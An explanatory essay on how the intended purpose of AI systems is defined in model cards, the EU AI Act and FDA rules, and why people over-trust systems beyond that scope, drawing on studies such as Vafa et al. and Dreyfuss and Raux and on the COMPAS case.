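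This leaves open whether a contract exists when the user assumes one that the developer never offered. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation, even when the agreement is only a social expectation. But a parent can't create an obligation for a company just by expecting something of it. In an ordinary contract dispute, a court would ask what the company said and did to encourage the expectation.

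Later papers differ on who sets the contract. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats contracts as explicit commitments set in advance, typically by the system's designers, so the translator would have no contract about doses. In *Trust in AI* (2022), the person who wants to trust the system defines the contract, then uses evidence about the system's behaviour to estimate its chance of success. The parent's contract would then be as valid as any other, and the translator would probably fulfil it.

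The second approach fits better with Jacovi and colleagues' formal definition of warranted trust. Although they give a user's mistaken assumption about a contract as an example of unwarranted trust, their definition counts trust as warranted if it results from the system's ability to keep the contract, whatever the developer had in mind. A bilingual parent who has checked the translator on dozens of Spanish sentences about medicine can therefore have warranted trust in it, even though its developers never meant to uphold any contract about medicine. So can the clinician who first tried the X-ray aid on children's images. Only the first approach, however, identifies what the developers have promised.

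Making contracts explicit also makes them narrower. *A Dempster-Shafer approach to trustworthy AI* (2022) discusses software that labels the parts of medical images. Its sample contract is that the software always labels the heart on the left side of the body in chest scans. The software could keep this contract and still outline the heart badly. Developers can also limit the contract to scans of sufficient quality, or write different versions for different contexts.

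Even this contract has a gap. A few people are born with their heart on the right, and software that met the contract would be wrong for them. A developer could add an exception, and perhaps another for patients who have had a lung removed, which can shift the heart. Each exception would give users more to read before they could tell whether the software suited a particular patient.

### What developers write down

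AI developers most often state what a model is for in a model card, a short document published with the model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card's section on intended use covers the main uses the developers had in mind, the people they expected to use the model, and uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope part should mention related contexts in which users might be tempted to try the model.

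"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card suggests uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures. It rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how faces looked, not how anyone felt. This is a good out-of-scope entry because it covers a mistake a sensible person could easily make and gives a reason readers can apply to other cases.

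Most model cards contain nothing this useful. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 32,111 model cards that developers had posted by October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. About 43% of the models on the site had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but a section on limitations in only 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of the cards had a section on limitations.

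Liang and colleagues found that, of the sections on uses that developers had filled in, 58.2% described what the model was for, but only 8.1% discussed misuse or out-of-scope uses. They identified the sections by searching for keywords, so they would have missed some warnings that developers had put elsewhere. Developers may leave out these limits partly because they are hard to write about. Hugging Face's own research found that developers considered the sections on uses and limitations the hardest to write.

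A newer count gives a very different figure. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at 100 Hugging Face model cards and found some mention of out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. This doesn't show that developers have improved since 2022, because the sample is much smaller than Liang and colleagues' 32,111 cards and the percentage is of all cards, not just those with a section on uses. Mamirov and colleagues also found usage information under 97 different section names, so a reader comparing two models may not know where to look.

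Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used software to convert the public information about 97,940 models into a standard, machine-readable format. The software found technical limitations for 16.74% of the models and an intended use for none of them. This probably means that the software missed some of what the cards contained, rather than that developers never stated an intended use. It also found no training information for any model, although Liang and colleagues had found a section on training in most cards. Even so, a company that checks models automatically would find no statement of intended use, even where a human reader might.

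Filling in a model card also doesn't mean that users will act on it. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In the first group of 26 models, the new cards made no clear difference to downloads, though the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. In the second group of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while those of similar models without new cards didn't change significantly. But downloads don't show whether people read about the models' limits or kept within them.

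In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) raise the more basic objection that model cards are part of an approach to trustworthy AI that favours the views of developers and institutions over those of users and communities. They want developers to record whom they consulted. Consultation has practical as well as moral value in deciding a system's scope. For example, developers who had talked to a few parents before writing the translator's packaging would probably have heard about pharmacies.

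### Whose words count in law

Legislators and regulators have had to choose among the four answers because a company's duties often depend on what its product is for. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is roughly the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. Regulators determine the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation.

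The provider therefore decides, but only through what it has told others or put on record. For an X-ray aid, the brochure counts as well as the manual. If the manual limits the aid to adults and the brochure offers it "for every patient", the company can't simply ignore the brochure. But the definition has no rule for which document takes precedence, so a regulator or court may have to resolve the contradiction.

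The Act deals with users' behaviour through a separate idea, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means using a system in a way that doesn't fit its intended purpose but that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. "Misuse" is broader here than in Lee and See, since it could include people who knowingly go beyond the instructions. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers of these systems will have to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Organizations that use the systems will have to follow the instructions.

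Suppose an X-ray aid falls under these rules and its manual limits it to adults. Using it on a child would be outside its intended purpose. But emergency departments treat both adults and children, often with the same equipment, so the company could hardly call this use unforeseeable. The Act would therefore require the company to consider the risk in advance and the hospital not to use the aid that way.

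Under US Food and Drug Administration regulations, a medical device's intended use is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators infer this intent from what these people or their representatives say, how the device is designed, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. A company's private intentions don't count. If a company labels an X-ray reading aid for adults only but its sales staff demonstrate it on children's images at a children's hospital, the demonstration is evidence that the company intends it for use on children.

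Users' conduct can count too, if the company knows about it. But in 2021 the agency made clear that it wouldn't treat a company as intending a new use for an authorized device solely because the company knew doctors were using it that way. Otherwise, a doctor who tried an adult device on a child could change the device's legal purpose just by telling the manufacturer.

Under both definitions, performance alone does not determine a system's intended purpose. If the company had consistently limited an aid to adults, its intended purpose would not include children, even if it worked perfectly on them. Good performance could help the company get permission to extend the purpose.

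These definitions are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, such as one that can write letters, summarize reports and answer questions. The EU AI Act treats such models separately and defines them partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers generally have to tell other companies that build on these models about the models' capabilities and limitations, including the tasks they are meant to perform, but a list that includes a task as broad as "answering questions" rules out very few uses.

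The Act deals with this partly by shifting the provider's duties to a company that gives a system a new purpose. If a recruitment agency takes a general-purpose system that isn't classed as high-risk and turns it into a tool for rejecting job applicants, the agency can become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the provider's obligations. This works when a company deliberately changes the purpose, but less well when a person asks a chatbot for help with a lease and then, a minute later, about a lump in the neck, because neither the user nor the company has clearly decided on a new purpose, whatever the terms of use say.

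### A corrections tool in the courtroom

An institution can also openly use a tool for a new purpose. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its best-known legal test is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges in a case over a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of reoffending, and mentioned the scores when passing sentence.

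Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he couldn't check how it had reached the scores. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It acknowledged that the developers had made COMPAS for the state's corrections department to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. It still allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as they didn't use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports that judges receive to include warnings about the tool's limits.

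The four answers also differ in this case. The designers didn't originally intend the tool for sentencing. The report on Loomis included an unusually clear written caution that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. But a judge could reasonably think that a score for the risk of reoffending was relevant, since protecting the public is one purpose of a sentence. Even perfect performance at predicting reoffending wouldn't show how much punishment someone deserves. A tool can perform the same calculation equally well in a new context without answering the question people have there.

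The designers' intent had also changed over time. *Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues, described testimony in another Wisconsin case by Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS. Brennan said that he hadn't designed it for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts, but had gradually become more open to its use there. An investigator who fills a gap with the designer's intent therefore has to decide which year's intent to use.

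The Supreme Court knew what COMPAS was for, so its decision doesn't fit a scope mismatch caused by a mistaken belief. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, the court acted more like the third party who completes an unfinished contract, although there was no contract with Loomis. The judge was the trustor, but Loomis was the one who would go to prison for longer if the scores were wrong, and nothing he could have read beforehand would have protected him.

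### Should users read, or should designers foresee?

Those who hold users responsible can point out that developers will never think of everything. The reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give for why contracts are incomplete apply to instruction manuals too, and each extra warning takes time to write and makes the others harder to find. Users also know things that developers can't, for example that today's patient is a child or that the next customer speaks Lao. If a manual clearly states that a device is for adults only, it seems unfair to blame the company when a clinician doesn't read it.

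This argument assumes there is something clear to read. Liang and colleagues' figures suggest that there often isn't, at least for models on Hugging Face. When developers do write something, it may protect them more than it informs readers. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the filled-in sections on limitations included a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% across all models. A typical disclaimer is that the model is "not intended for production", meaning use in a working product. This rules out nearly everything a business might want to do with the model, including uses where it works well, so it does little to help readers tell good uses from bad ones.

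Designers can often prevent a misunderstanding with much less effort than buyers can. Suppose 10,000 people buy the translator and each needs ten minutes to read the leaflet. Together they would spend almost 1,700 hours on it. An engineer could perhaps spend a week adding a notice that appears whenever someone selects Lao, and it would reach even people who had thrown the leaflet away. The designers also know how little they tested the translator in Lao, which buyers can find out only when it mistranslates something.

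Designers should not have to foresee everything. If they were responsible for every possible reading of a vague specification, they would have good reason to warn against everything, or to sell the translator only for a narrow use such as ordering dinner in Spanish. The legal test of reasonable foreseeability avoids this extreme, but a use can seem much easier to foresee after an accident. For example, a pharmacy seems an obvious place to use a translator once a child has had the wrong dose.

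A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each side knows or could easily learn. Designers should answer for how people will predictably read the words and pictures they chose, and for keeping quiet about weaknesses they knew of. Users should answer for unusual features of their own situation if the designers have told them enough to see that these features matter. By this standard, the parent at the pharmacy is hardly to blame, because the advertisement showed exactly that scene and the parent had no practical way to test the translator on the spot.

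A hospital that buys 50 translators for its wards has less excuse. It knows that its staff will use them to take medical histories, and it can ask the seller for test results or run a trial with its own interpreters. Individual nurses may have no say in the purchase, so it would be unfair to expect each of them to find the problem alone. Similarly, the institutions that adopted the tool in *Loomis* could study it much more easily than the defendant could. Disputes over driver-assistance systems raise the same question of how to divide blame between a company and a driver.

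### Good uses that nobody intended

A rule that people must always keep to a system's stated purpose would prevent much harm, but also some valuable uses. Doctors often prescribe children medicines that manufacturers have tested only on adults, because there is no better treatment. Jacovi and colleagues mention a model that is useless for classifying medical samples, the job its developers trained it for, but reveals strong correlations. Researchers can trust it as a source of ideas about what causes a disease, even though they can't trust its diagnoses.

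Such uses are defensible because the people involved know they are going beyond the system's stated purpose. They can then look for other evidence, compare the risk with that of the alternatives, and watch for mistakes. For example, a researcher who takes a correlation from the failed model will test it before telling anyone that it shows what causes a disease.

The translator could be valuable in the same way. Suppose a patient who speaks only Lao arrives at a hospital in severe pain, and no interpreter can be reached by phone. A translator that gets one sentence in three wrong may still be better than gestures. If the nurse knows how unreliable it is, she can ask short questions, repeat the important ones in different words, and have the patient point to where it hurts. Otherwise, she may ask about allergies only once and write down a mistranslated answer.

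## Why do people believe a system can handle more than it was built for?

The nurse who falls back on the translator for a Lao-speaking patient knows how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a colleague has watched it handle Spanish for a month and has never seen the leaflet. Nobody has told her anything false, but she has to guess what else it can do from what she has seen, and she may well overestimate it.

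### Reasoning from performance to purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past reliability. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it. People also infer one kind from another. An operator who has watched a machine perform can guess how it works, and from that can guess what its designers intended.

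The clinician with the X-ray aid might reason that because the aid keeps finding fractures, it must be able to recognize them much as she does. She might then assume that it is meant for finding fractures and, since children break bones too, that it should work on children. Each step sounds sensible, but she has gone from "finds fractures in adults" to "finds fractures". Children's bones have growth plates, soft areas near the ends that can look like breaks on an X-ray, and an aid trained only on adults may have had no examples of them.

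The clinician can't discover her mistake from her results with adults, because an aid built for all ages could have produced the same results. Performance in one context is compatible with many purposes, and she has assumed the broadest. Lee and See suggest that designs which make it easier to draw inferences between performance, process and purpose would lead to more appropriate trust. That depends on whether the inferences are right, and the clinician very easily drew a wrong one.

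Lee and See also describe three routes by which people turn information into trust. On the *analytic* route, a person weighs evidence and works out what to expect. On the *analogical* route, the person puts the system into a category and trusts it accordingly, often based on rules, reputation or gossip. On the *affective* route, trust is a feeling that rises when the system meets expectations and falls when it violates them. Lee and See think that careful analysis is the least typical of the three, and that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse.

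People can misjudge a system's scope by any of these routes. The clinician reasoned analytically. A new doctor might instead assume that the aid works on patients because the hospital bought it and hospitals buy proper medical devices. Gossip can also counteract what people learn from experience. In one study that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were offset this effect.

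The affective route is particularly weak in new contexts. Lee and See cite a gambling experiment in which healthy participants began to avoid the risky choices before they could identify them as risky, apparently because earlier losses had left them uneasy. This kind of unease develops only after some losses. If the clinician has never seen the aid fail, she will probably feel as comfortable with the first child she uses it on as with the thousandth adult. This is an inference from the gambling result, and the experiment did not test it.

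### Predicting one answer from another

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, answer so many kinds of question that no user could try them all. A user sees a few answers and guesses how the model would do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make these guesses and called the rule behind them the *human generalization function*.

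Let *f* be a model and *x* a question. A person starts with a prior belief, *b*(*x* | *f*), which is how likely they think the model is to answer *x* correctly, from 0 to 1. They then see a different question, *x*′, and the model's answer to it. Their revised belief about the first question is *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). What they have inferred is the difference:

change in belief = *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

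For example, someone might give a model a 60% chance of answering a question about metabolism, see it get a chemistry question wrong, and lower the figure to 45%, a change of −0.15.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such examples from people recruited online, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks for language models. The questions ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. Respondents judged an unnamed, hypothetical model, so they couldn't draw on a particular product's reputation.

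For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people didn't change their belief. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program during the survey to find pairs that were more likely to change someone's mind, and used those more often. The 18,972 examples are good evidence about which answers affect people's expectations, but expectations change more often in them than they would for random pairs.

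This *sparse* updating isn't necessarily cautious. A program trained on the survey predicts that people who see a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom are unlikely to change their minds about its arithmetic. Someone who began by giving the model an 80% chance of getting arithmetic right would probably still give it 80%, without having seen it add two numbers. If most answers don't change people's minds, much of what they believe about a model's scope must come from what they assumed before they used it.

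People also respond more to mistakes than to successes. The program's average predicted chance that a respondent would revise a belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Respondents' explanations suggest they were judging how hard each question was and what kind of knowledge it needed. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". Another lowered their estimate because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

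These are reasonable ways to judge a person, and a small additional survey suggests that they work better on people than on language models. Vafa and colleagues showed respondents answers to chemistry and logic questions without saying which came from people and which from language models. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. The survey covered only two tasks, and the human answers came from 15 people. But respondents couldn't tell the two kinds of answer apart, so the difference probably arose because their expectations fitted people better, not because they judged machines by a special rule.

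### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually score a model on a fixed set of questions. If *p*(*x*) is the share of the test that question *x* makes up, and *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the sum over all questions of:

*p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

In ordinary use, people decide which questions to give the model. Vafa and colleagues replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x* | *f*), the share that question *x* makes up of what people give to model *f*, so that performance is the sum of:

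*h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The new term depends on the model because people choose questions based on what they believe it can do. For instance, they might use it whenever they think it has at least a 90% chance of being right. A model can therefore do badly because it gets many things wrong or because people use it for tasks it does poorly.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The weaker one can only do arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose a user has equal numbers of all three kinds of question. She correctly concludes that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic. But when she sees the stronger model handle multivariable calculus, she concludes that it can do all of mathematics.

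| | Questions it can answer | Score if given all three kinds | Questions the user gives it | Score on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Arithmetic | One third | Arithmetic | 100% |
| Stronger model | Arithmetic, multivariable calculus | Two thirds | All three kinds | Two thirds |

The stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can and more, so it can't score lower on a fixed test. It scores lower here only because the user misjudges which questions it can answer. If she didn't ask it about single-variable calculus, it would also score 100%, on twice as many questions.

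Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model gives her 100 right answers and leaves her to do the other 200 questions herself. The stronger model gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful to her. She might prefer the stronger model for homework, but she should prefer the weaker one for calculating the load on a bridge.

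Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, as long as the better model gets something wrong and the worse one gets something right. The proof imagines a user who asks the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. A higher test score therefore doesn't guarantee better results in use, but the proof doesn't show that real users often choose so badly.

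Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models with the beliefs people would have about them. A model scored high if people were confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. When both kinds of case counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest, at 0.569. The researchers then gave mistakes more weight, to represent users who would rely on a model only if they were very sure of it. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

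This is the basis for their finding that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence is weaker than that finding suggests. The gap between first and last place is only 0.013. GPT-4 was still ahead for users who wanted to be 90% sure, so the order reverses only for very cautious users. The program trained on the survey also predicted the beliefs used in this part of the study, and nobody chose questions to give to GPT-4.

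A more robust result from the scores is that people could hardly tell in advance which questions any of the models would get wrong. When mistakes carry 99 times the weight, a model's score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers it gets wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would give the model about a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was going to fail, and this was true of all eight models, not just GPT-4.

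All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Llama-2, one of the larger ones, could work out a quantity in economics but failed a sum with small whole numbers. Newer models probably don't make that sort of mistake. The way people draw inferences may change more slowly, although years of using chatbots could have altered that too. Checking both would require a new survey with current models.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of 7,200 trials, their estimate didn't change. The feedback came from the same kind of task they were judging the AI on, so they had little reason to dismiss it as irrelevant.

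People may leave a belief unchanged for reasons other than thinking that two questions are unrelated. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers, or change their minds by too little to report. In their benchmark for a rational user, a belief of 70% that rests on the equivalent of ten past observations should fall to about 64% after one failure. Someone who thinks in multiples of ten might leave it at 70%. When participants revised their answers, they moved them on average almost as far as the benchmark required.

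### Treating what is hard for people as hard for machines

The user in the calculus example assumed that a model that could do harder calculus could also do easier calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. They suggest that people imagine a single scale of ability, on which anyone who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. People therefore treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability. This reasoning works fairly well for schoolchildren sitting a mathematics test, but it works for a machine only if the same tasks are hard for it.

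Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its chance of success was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. They then paid participants to predict how well either a randomly chosen person or ChatGPT would do. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, participants' estimates fell by about 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have suspected that ChatGPT was different, but they still relied on human difficulty, which did not predict its success.

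As the theory predicts, participants lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux varied which result each person saw, so this is good evidence that the difficulty of a task affects how far people generalize from it. They think the theory also explains the pattern Vafa and colleagues found. If people believe that ability in mathematics goes with ability in physics but not in literature, a correct answer in mathematics will change their expectations only about physics.

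A second experiment gave participants plenty of time to learn. They saw two sets of problems, marked blue and green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. Participants chose between people and the AI 60 times and found out after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who should do ten more problems of each colour.

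Dreyfuss and Raux randomly assigned half their participants to an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the other half to a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal terms. In the first group, 34% ended up giving everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the second, and 55% found the best policy, compared with 73%. Because the assignment was random, the human-like presentation very probably caused these differences. They argue that it encouraged people to think of the AI as having a general level of ability, but this is partly an assumption, because a name and a typing effect could also make an AI more likeable.

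The mistake made only a small difference in this case. On the final 20 problems, the best policy would average about 14.4 right answers, and giving everything to the AI would average about 13.2. The researchers had also picked the two sets to make over-adoption as likely as possible. If an AI scored 20% on the tasks that people find easy, the same belief would lead to far more wrong answers, although people might also notice the mistake sooner.

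Projection can also make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, one useless answer might explain where in the car to put the seat, and another might recommend baby food. A person could more easily have made the first mistake. Among participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so those who were put off probably underestimated the range of questions it could handle.

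People also project their own preferences onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people relied on what they would have chosen themselves about as much when predicting a generative AI's choices as when predicting other people's, but their predictions about other people were considerably more accurate. A user might therefore let an AI make a decision it wasn't designed to make, such as how much risk to take with her savings, because she assumes it would weigh the options as she does.

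Specialists can make similar mistakes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models in place of human participants that human-like answers on one task may lead them to expect human-like performance on related tasks. Its example is a model that defines "metaphor" correctly but can't pick out the metaphors in a text. If a person gave the same definition, it would be good evidence that they could pick them out.

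### From one part to the whole system

A person who trusts one part of a system might extend that trust to its other parts. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, tested this with a simulated flying task. Participants kept a target in their sights while they monitored several gauges, with automated aids to warn them of problems. When one aid was perfectly reliable and another wasn't, participants treated the two much alike, as if they were judging a single system, rather than relying more on the perfect one.

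In this experiment, the poor aid made people rely less on the good one. This is direct evidence that people merge their trust across parts, but only indirect evidence that a good part makes people trust a bad one too much. Participants could also watch both aids at work. Trust beyond a system's intended scope is more worrying when it extends to a part the person has never seen in use, such as the X-ray aid's separate function for dating old fractures.

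Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Lee and See report that when one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators trusted that controller less but went on trusting similar controllers that worked independently of it. They conclude that how much people separate their trust in one part of a system from their trust in another depends on the information they have and what they are trying to do. This may explain the disagreement, since an operator who has to decide which pump to run by hand has a reason to keep track of each controller, while a busy pilot with two similar warnings may not bother.

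A chatbot offers very few cues of this kind. It answers questions about cooking, law and medicine in the same window and in the same tone, and nothing on the screen separates one ability from another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it. This fits both Keller and Rice's result and the single scale of ability that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. It fits less well with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers changed nobody's mind about other questions. The two findings are compatible if people start with a general impression of how good an AI is and seldom revise it, but no single experiment has tested this.

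### What a label or a role suggests

People are sometimes told what a system is for, so they don't have to infer its purpose from its performance. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read a description of the automation's purpose and had high trust in that purpose before they had seen how the system performed. Labels can also affect judgements of quality. In another study, people thought a television set that showed only news delivered better content than one that showed a variety of programmes.

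Roles can also lead people to expect too much of a system. Lee and See write that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. They warn that trust based on a category can be fragile, since the assurances apply under normal conditions. It can also be wrong from the start if someone puts a machine in the wrong category. For instance, a patient may assume that a hospital's chatbot is backed by the hospital's doctors, when the hospital bought it to answer questions about parking. The names of driver-assistance products may mislead drivers in the same way.

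*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes a striking experiment on trust in a role. Each participant followed a robot to a meeting room in a university building. The robot took a sensible route for half of them and guided the other half badly, taking a detour. While the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up and pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. They could follow the robot or leave the way they had come in, which had exit signs.

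In a study by Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected the bad guidance to discourage people from following the robot. It carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, and some participants mentioned the sign when they explained their decision. The researchers suggested that the robot had become a kind of authority in the stress of the moment.

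Smaller follow-up studies gave participants stronger reasons to doubt the robot. In one, the robot broke down on the way to the meeting room and a researcher said so. In another, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible way out during the emergency. Most participants still didn't leave by the door they had come in through. Some followed the robot's directions and others stayed beside it.

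People often cite this experiment as proof that we trust machines too much, but it is an awkward example of people misjudging what a system was built for. If a robot's sign identifies it as an emergency guide, evacuating people is part of its stated purpose, so participants who believed the sign were not mistaken about what the robot was for. If participants who had seen it take a detour made a mistake, it was in how they weighed that stated purpose against the robot's poor performance. Those it had guided well came closer to generalizing from one context to another, because finding a meeting room in a quiet building is poor evidence that a robot can find a safe exit from a fire.

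The experiment also doesn't show how much the sign mattered, because every participant saw it. A fair test would have some participants meet the same robot without the sign. Participants also had other reasons to follow the robot. It was offering directions in a smoky corridor, it might have had information about where the fire was, and they could see no downside to following it.

It is hard to say how far the result applies outside the laboratory. Most of the participants were student volunteers who knew the study involved a robot, and they may have trusted the researchers not to put them in danger. In a real fire, they might have hurried to the door they knew or followed the crowd. But real smoke leaves less time to think, which could make people more likely to do what they are told. All 26 participants followed the robot, which is too consistent to put down to chance, but the study tested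 only one robot, in one building, in one kind of staged emergency.

### Mental models and the evidence about causes

Psychologists call a person's working idea of a system a *mental model*. It might include what the system does, how it works and what it resembles. The believed scope of the kitchen scale or the X-ray aid, meaning where the person thinks it will work, is one part of such a model.

Researchers have often studied people's mental models of AI, but in ways that are hard to combine. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit these models and found that the studies defined and measured them differently. Some studies cover what people think about one particular system, and others cover a whole class, such as AI in general. Many include analogies and comparisons with people, as well as what a system does and how it works.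 Researchers often choose a method based on the type of system and the habits of their research community more than on theory.

People may believe that a class of systems can do something without believing that every system in it can. A clinician may believe that "AI can read X-rays" and also know that the aid she uses is for adults only. A survey about AI in general would pick up the first belief but miss the second, which is the one that will affect what she does with a child's X-ray.

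Projection has the firmest causal support of the explanations for why people overestimate a system's scope, because Dreyfuss and Raux changed what people saw and their beliefs changed as predicted. Human-like presentation also has experimental support, but only from a little over a hundred people and one old model. Keller and Rice's experiment supports the idea that people merge their trust in a system's separate parts, though mainly in ways that lead to too little trust. The evidence that labels and roles make people think a system can do more is weaker, because the robot study didn't vary the sign. The idea that feelings lead people to overestimate scope is still mostly just plausible. None of these experiments combined a system whose designed scope was known, changes to one possible cause at a time, and a count of how often people relied on the system beyond that scope.

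We might expect people who understand how a system works to judge it better. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a job application cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested sentences. Beforehand, half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and half watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammatical mistakes in some of the suggestions. In a pilot with eight people, those who saw the longer explanation had accepted 11% of the faulty suggestions, compared with 22% for the others.

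In the main experiment, participants who had seen the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of its faulty suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people overconfident in it. The experiment needs repeating, because it had 48 participants and the pilot pointed in the opposite direction. It also didn't test use outside the system's scope, since anyone would expect a writing assistant to handle grammar. But it does suggest that knowing how a system works can make people more comfortable with it without helping them spot its failures. For a clinician, a lecture on how neural networks recognize fractures might be less useful than one sentence about the age of the patients in the training data, and training courses differ in which of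 the two they provide.

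## Do people notice when a situation falls outside a system's scope?

A clinician who knows that the developers trained her X-ray aid only on adults still has to notice when a patient falls outside that group. This is easy with a six-year-old but harder with a tall 16-year-old boy on a busy night, when the X-ray reaches her with only a name and a number.

### Why the boundary is hard to see

The fracture-detection aid shows a child's X-ray in the same window as an adult's. If it can only answer "fracture" or "no fracture", it will give one of those answers for any image, including an X-ray of a child or a dog, or a photograph of a bicycle. Developers can add warnings about unfamiliar inputs, but without one the screen looks the same whether or not the aid was designed for that kind of image.

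A model can also do well for reasons that hold only in familiar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) mentions language-processing models that had learned three unreliable rules about sentence structure. The models did about as well as chance on sentences where those rules failed.

The clinician could use the aid's mistakes to find the boundary if she heard about them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that people often hear about mistakes late or never. A long-term investment takes years to judge, and a college that rejects an applicant never learns how she would have done there. Feedback can also be one-sided. When Lai and colleagues ran a model that reported toxic comments on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too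 many false alarms. The moderators could see those mistakes but would have had much more trouble spotting toxic comments the model missed.

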